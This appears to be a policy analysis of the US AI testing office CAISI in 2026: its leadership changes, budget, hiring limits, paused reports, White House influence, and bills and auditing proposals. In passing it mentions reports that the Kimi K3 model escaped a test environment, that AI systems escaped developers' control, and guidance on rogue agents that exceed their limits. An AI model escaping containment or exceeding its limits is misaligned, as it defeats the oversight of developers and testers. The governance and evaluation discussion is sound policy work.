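Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House removed him because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Transformer attributes the removal only partly to those ties.

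Caution about a head who comes from a company that CAISI tests is reasonable. Governments usually handle such conflicts by making officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Hostility towards one company is a different reason to object to a candidate, and a worrying one for a testing office. Many of the people who understand leading models best have worked for one of a few developers, and CAISI can't recruit them if the White House may object to the developer.

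Chris Fall took over the same month. In June, when the Commerce Department was about to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. CAISI seems to have run its own tests a few days before the models went offline. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

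Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason, and PYMNTS reports that the post was always meant to be temporary. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence for Burns, and Khanna writes earlier in the letter that Fall resigned.

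Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI while remaining director of NIST. Khanna's letter mentions reports that the administration would need several more weeks to nominate a permanent director. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, almost four months after Fall left.

### What the money covers

Accounts of CAISI's funding differ widely, mostly because they count different things. These are the main sums for fiscal 2026:

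| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | All of NIST |
| $55 million | NIST's AI research and measurement work, including CAISI |
| Up to $10 million | CAISI's share of the $55 million |
| $10 million | A loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years |

CAISI's share of the $55 million is "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That maximum is about half a percent of what Congress gave NIST. Most of the $55 million goes to other AI work at NIST, presumably including the AITE testing platform.

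Comparisons with the UK AI Security Institute also differ because they count CAISI's budget differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer adds half the loan, for a total of $15 million, and writes that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

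In a hypothetical $10 million budget, 30 employees would cost $7.5 million if each cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space. That would leave $2.5 million for computing, outside experts and everything else. At the prices Lee and Brumley paid, testing one model, Mythos Preview, five times on one benchmark, ExploitBench, would cost about $42,000, or nearly 2% of that remainder. CAISI may pay less when a developer gives it access, but it has to pay for the servers on which it runs Chinese models.

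### Hiring against the companies it tests

CAISI's exact size is hard to establish. Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and AP mentions departures from CAISI without saying how many.

In December 2025 CAISI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, and specialists in cybersecurity and measurement. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists three ways to work with the center: a federal job, a guest researcher arrangement, or a collaboration through a nonprofit. CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington. The San Francisco office makes it easier for CAISI and AI companies to recruit from each other.

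Pay is the main obstacle to hiring. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all federal employees. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, so they would take a pay cut of at least 80% to join CAISI. Some also own shares in private companies, which further complicates government employment.

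Even so, Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models, as its head of AI safety. Such people presumably come for reasons other than money, like access to unreleased models or a chance to influence policy. They would have less reason to stay if officials ignored their findings or kept them from publishing.

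Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reported that he also spoke about the difficulty of competing with private salaries. More money would let CAISI hire more people and buy more computing power, but it wouldn't raise the legal limit on each employee's pay.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The pause was to last while the administration put Trump's June executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, AP wrote that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The dates of CAISI's publications don't support such a broad statement:

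| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 17 September | CAISI assesses GLM-5.3 |
| October | CAISI, the NSA and CISA issue guidance on agents that exceed their limits |
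| 8 November | AP reports that CAISI has stopped publishing |
| 24 November | CAISI publishes draft guidance on measuring uplift |

CAISI assessed three models in the nine weeks from 17 July, a faster pace than before the pause. The October guidance came out only weeks before AP's story. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, counts ten voluntary practices in the guidance.

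However, all three models were Chinese. Either the pause never applied to Chinese models or officials lifted it for them within about five weeks. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared nine days after CAISI finished testing, so any delay in publishing it was short.

AP's statement is more accurate for American models, but the June pause can't fully explain the lack of assessments. CAISI last published a full assessment of an American model in 2024, a year and a half before the pause. The pause may have stopped reports that CAISI was planning, or only made its existing practice official. Either way, people choosing between American products have no recent full assessment from CAISI to use.

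Senator Ted Budd asked about the missing reports in June, 17 days after the Wall Street Journal's story, though AP writes that Congress started asking in August. Budd supported the NSA's new role in testing but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, he particularly praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

Khanna's letter of 13 August put four sets of questions to Lutnick, with answers due by 1 September:

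- Why had the White House removed CAISI's two heads, why had CAISI taken down information about its testing agreements, and who or what had justified blocking its reports?
- How would the department respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and to reports that the model had escaped from a test environment?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
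- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The last question was Khanna's main concern. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese government narratives in 2025, but Khanna cited reports that it had stopped publishing such results. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion.

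This gap began before the pause. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had no test of political narratives, and officials reportedly ordered the pause in June. CAISI may have dropped the test to save time, or because hacking had become more urgent. CAISI's superiors may also have ordered it to drop the test, but the dates suggest that this order would have been separate from the pause.

The administration has also kept secret the testing framework it drew up under the June order. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is one of the two White House officials who reportedly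 help run CAISI.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

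A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI, which suggests the plan wasn't simply a takeover. The invitation would have come in April, the month the White House removed Burns. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, which fits this account.

On 8 November, AP reported a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about CAISI.

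All these sources are anonymous, so the details are uncertain. But they agree that the White House has gained direct influence over CAISI, even though they have different reasons to talk. They include a White House official, a Commerce official and two people who have left the government.

CAISI was never as independent as AP suggests by calling it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The President can fire the commerce secretary, so Trump could always have given CAISI orders through Lutnick. CAISI did have some distance from politics, because a White House adviser who wanted to change a report would have had to go through several people, including the head of an agency whose reputation depends on impartial measurement.

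An informal arrangement reduces that distance and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If CAISI doesn't publish a finished report, the decision could have come from Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross. Members of Congress already seem unsure whom to ask. Budd wrote to the White House about the missing reports, while Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's AI czar, with the job of coordinating federal work on AI. The post had been empty since David Sacks stepped down in March. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among the force's four leaders, so CAISI's results may have to pass through another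 office before they reach the people coordinating policy.

CAISI might also play a part in September's voluntary safety pact. After reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". AP reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies. CAISI would be an obvious choice, since it already has testing agreements with five major developers. But its staff would then be checking promises made to the President while reporting to his advisers, who might not welcome news that a company had broken one.

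### Could the White House change what CAISI finds?

Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, told AP that such institutions should be run by "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

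There is already fairly good evidence of muting. Besides the June pause, the Commerce Department in May removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

None of these reports gives an example of an altered finding. Altering results on Chinese open-weight models would be risky, because anyone with enough hardware can test the same model. The British institute and Irregular both tested GLM-5.2 and got results similar to CAISI's. Results on unreleased American models are much easier to change unnoticed, because outsiders usually see neither the model nor the report.

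Political pressure could work for or against the companies. An administration that wants to promote American AI might prefer mild findings, but one that is quarrelling with Anthropic might like a harsh finding about Claude. Either kind of pressure would make CAISI's work less useful to developers too, because they couldn't tell whether CAISI had reported a flaw for technical or political reasons.

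Others told AP that working closer to the President could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its experience in 2026 gives this view some support. CAISI had little influence on the decision about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had apparently tested the technology. PYMNTS points out that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Kratsios, to whom some of CAISI's officials would report, has publicly supported giving it more resources.

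The White House may also need CAISI's expertise. Trump's June order gave the classified tests to CISA, the NSA and the Treasury. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says CISA is "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the new testing framework, and Transformer cites a report that the role will be "crucial".

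The British institute shows that a testing office can be close to the head of government and still do respected work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. The difference may partly reflect what the companies chose to disclose, since both credited CAISI with finding flaws in 2025.

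However, Leung's position lets the institute advise the prime minister, while the reported American arrangement lets White House officials manage CAISI. CAISI could gain influence by advising officials without letting anyone else decide what it reports. A published rule requiring CAISI to release certain results within a fixed time, whatever they are, would protect it further. An informal request to report to an adviser offers no such protection. CAISI still had no permanent director by early November, though any benefits of the arrangement might take more than a few weeks to appear.

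### Putting CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI or defines its tasks, which is why Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its mission with a press statement. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would do both. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but the full House and the Senate had not yet voted on it.

The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That would double its present maximum, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Brian Babin, who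 chairs the Science Committee, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

Obernolte also proposed removing the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew that amendment too, because nobody yet knew the right number. If the provision lets CAISI hire these experts outside the usual federal rules, the limit could matter as much as the budget.

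The bill would mainly make CAISI more permanent. A future secretary couldn't abolish it simply by issuing a statement, and researchers might be more willing to join an office that will probably still exist in five years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The bill would do less to limit White House control. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions any requirement in the bill to publish results or any protection for the director. Without these, a president could still dismiss another director after four days, as happened to Burns, or pause another report.

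The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and CAISI's findings may hinder it. The Energy Department, for example, has supercomputers and experience with national security. Leaving Commerce might reduce this conflict of interest, but CAISI would still answer to the president.

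Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, take it out of NIST, and have it license private organizations that audit AI models. No developer now has to let anyone test its models. Under the bill, leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found this part too broad. Supporters of a stronger CAISI might therefore have to accept weaker state regulation.

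OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, according to AP. Extra funding would ease the shortage of staff and computing. OpenAI could benefit too, because a well-funded office could test its models faster and find flaws for free, without gaining any power to block a release. A developer's support is therefore not a sign that CAISI is strict enough, though the request may still be a good one.

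### A laboratory with its own pay scale

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a National AI Laboratory to address the hiring problem. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organization runs under a long-term contract with a government sponsor, as Caltech does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Because the researchers would work for the outside organization, federal pay limits and hiring rules wouldn't apply to them in the same way.

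A prototype of the proposed laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Even that would be more than CAISI costs now. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The laboratory would do research and large-scale testing, while CAISI would coordinate standards and help oversee the laboratory.

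The laboratory could also give researchers some protection from politics, since the White House couldn't dismiss them directly. But the Commerce Department would still pay for the laboratory and set its goals. The federation acknowledges that closer supervision by the Energy Department led to complaints of micromanagement at its laboratories. The federation also promises researchers the chance to publish, but this is only valuable if the contract also protects publication from interference by the sponsor.

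Recent centers of this kind also took a long time to set up, about 18 months from the first announcement. DeepSeek went from R1-0528 to V4 Pro in less time. CAISI would need more staff in the meantime.

The same proposal mentions a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could raise private money and pay for fellowships. This money could supplement CAISI's budget, but the federation doesn't think it could support a large technical staff over the long term. Any donations from AI companies would also make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests.

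### Auditors that companies don't choose

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia propose a way to test models without relying on one government office. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for private auditing firms, accredit those that meet them, and supervise their work. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign each company an auditor.

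This last step matters because a company that chooses its own auditor can also replace it. Suppose three firms offer to test a new model and one is known for mild reports. If the developer chooses, that firm will tend to get the work, and the other two will learn to write milder reports. Having the clearinghouse assign the work removes the incentive to please the developer. The plan would make testing depend less on developers' goodwill and, through its fees, less on annual votes in Congress.

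Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that the government should oversee outside experts instead of doing all the testing itself, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. Using outside experts would make findings harder to suppress, because officials would have to pressure several firms. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a White House that wanted to influence audits could try to control which firms the clearinghouse accredits.

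Participation would also be voluntary, as it is with CAISI. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join. Private auditors might lack the clearances to test for some kinds of weapons knowledge, so the government would still need its own testers.
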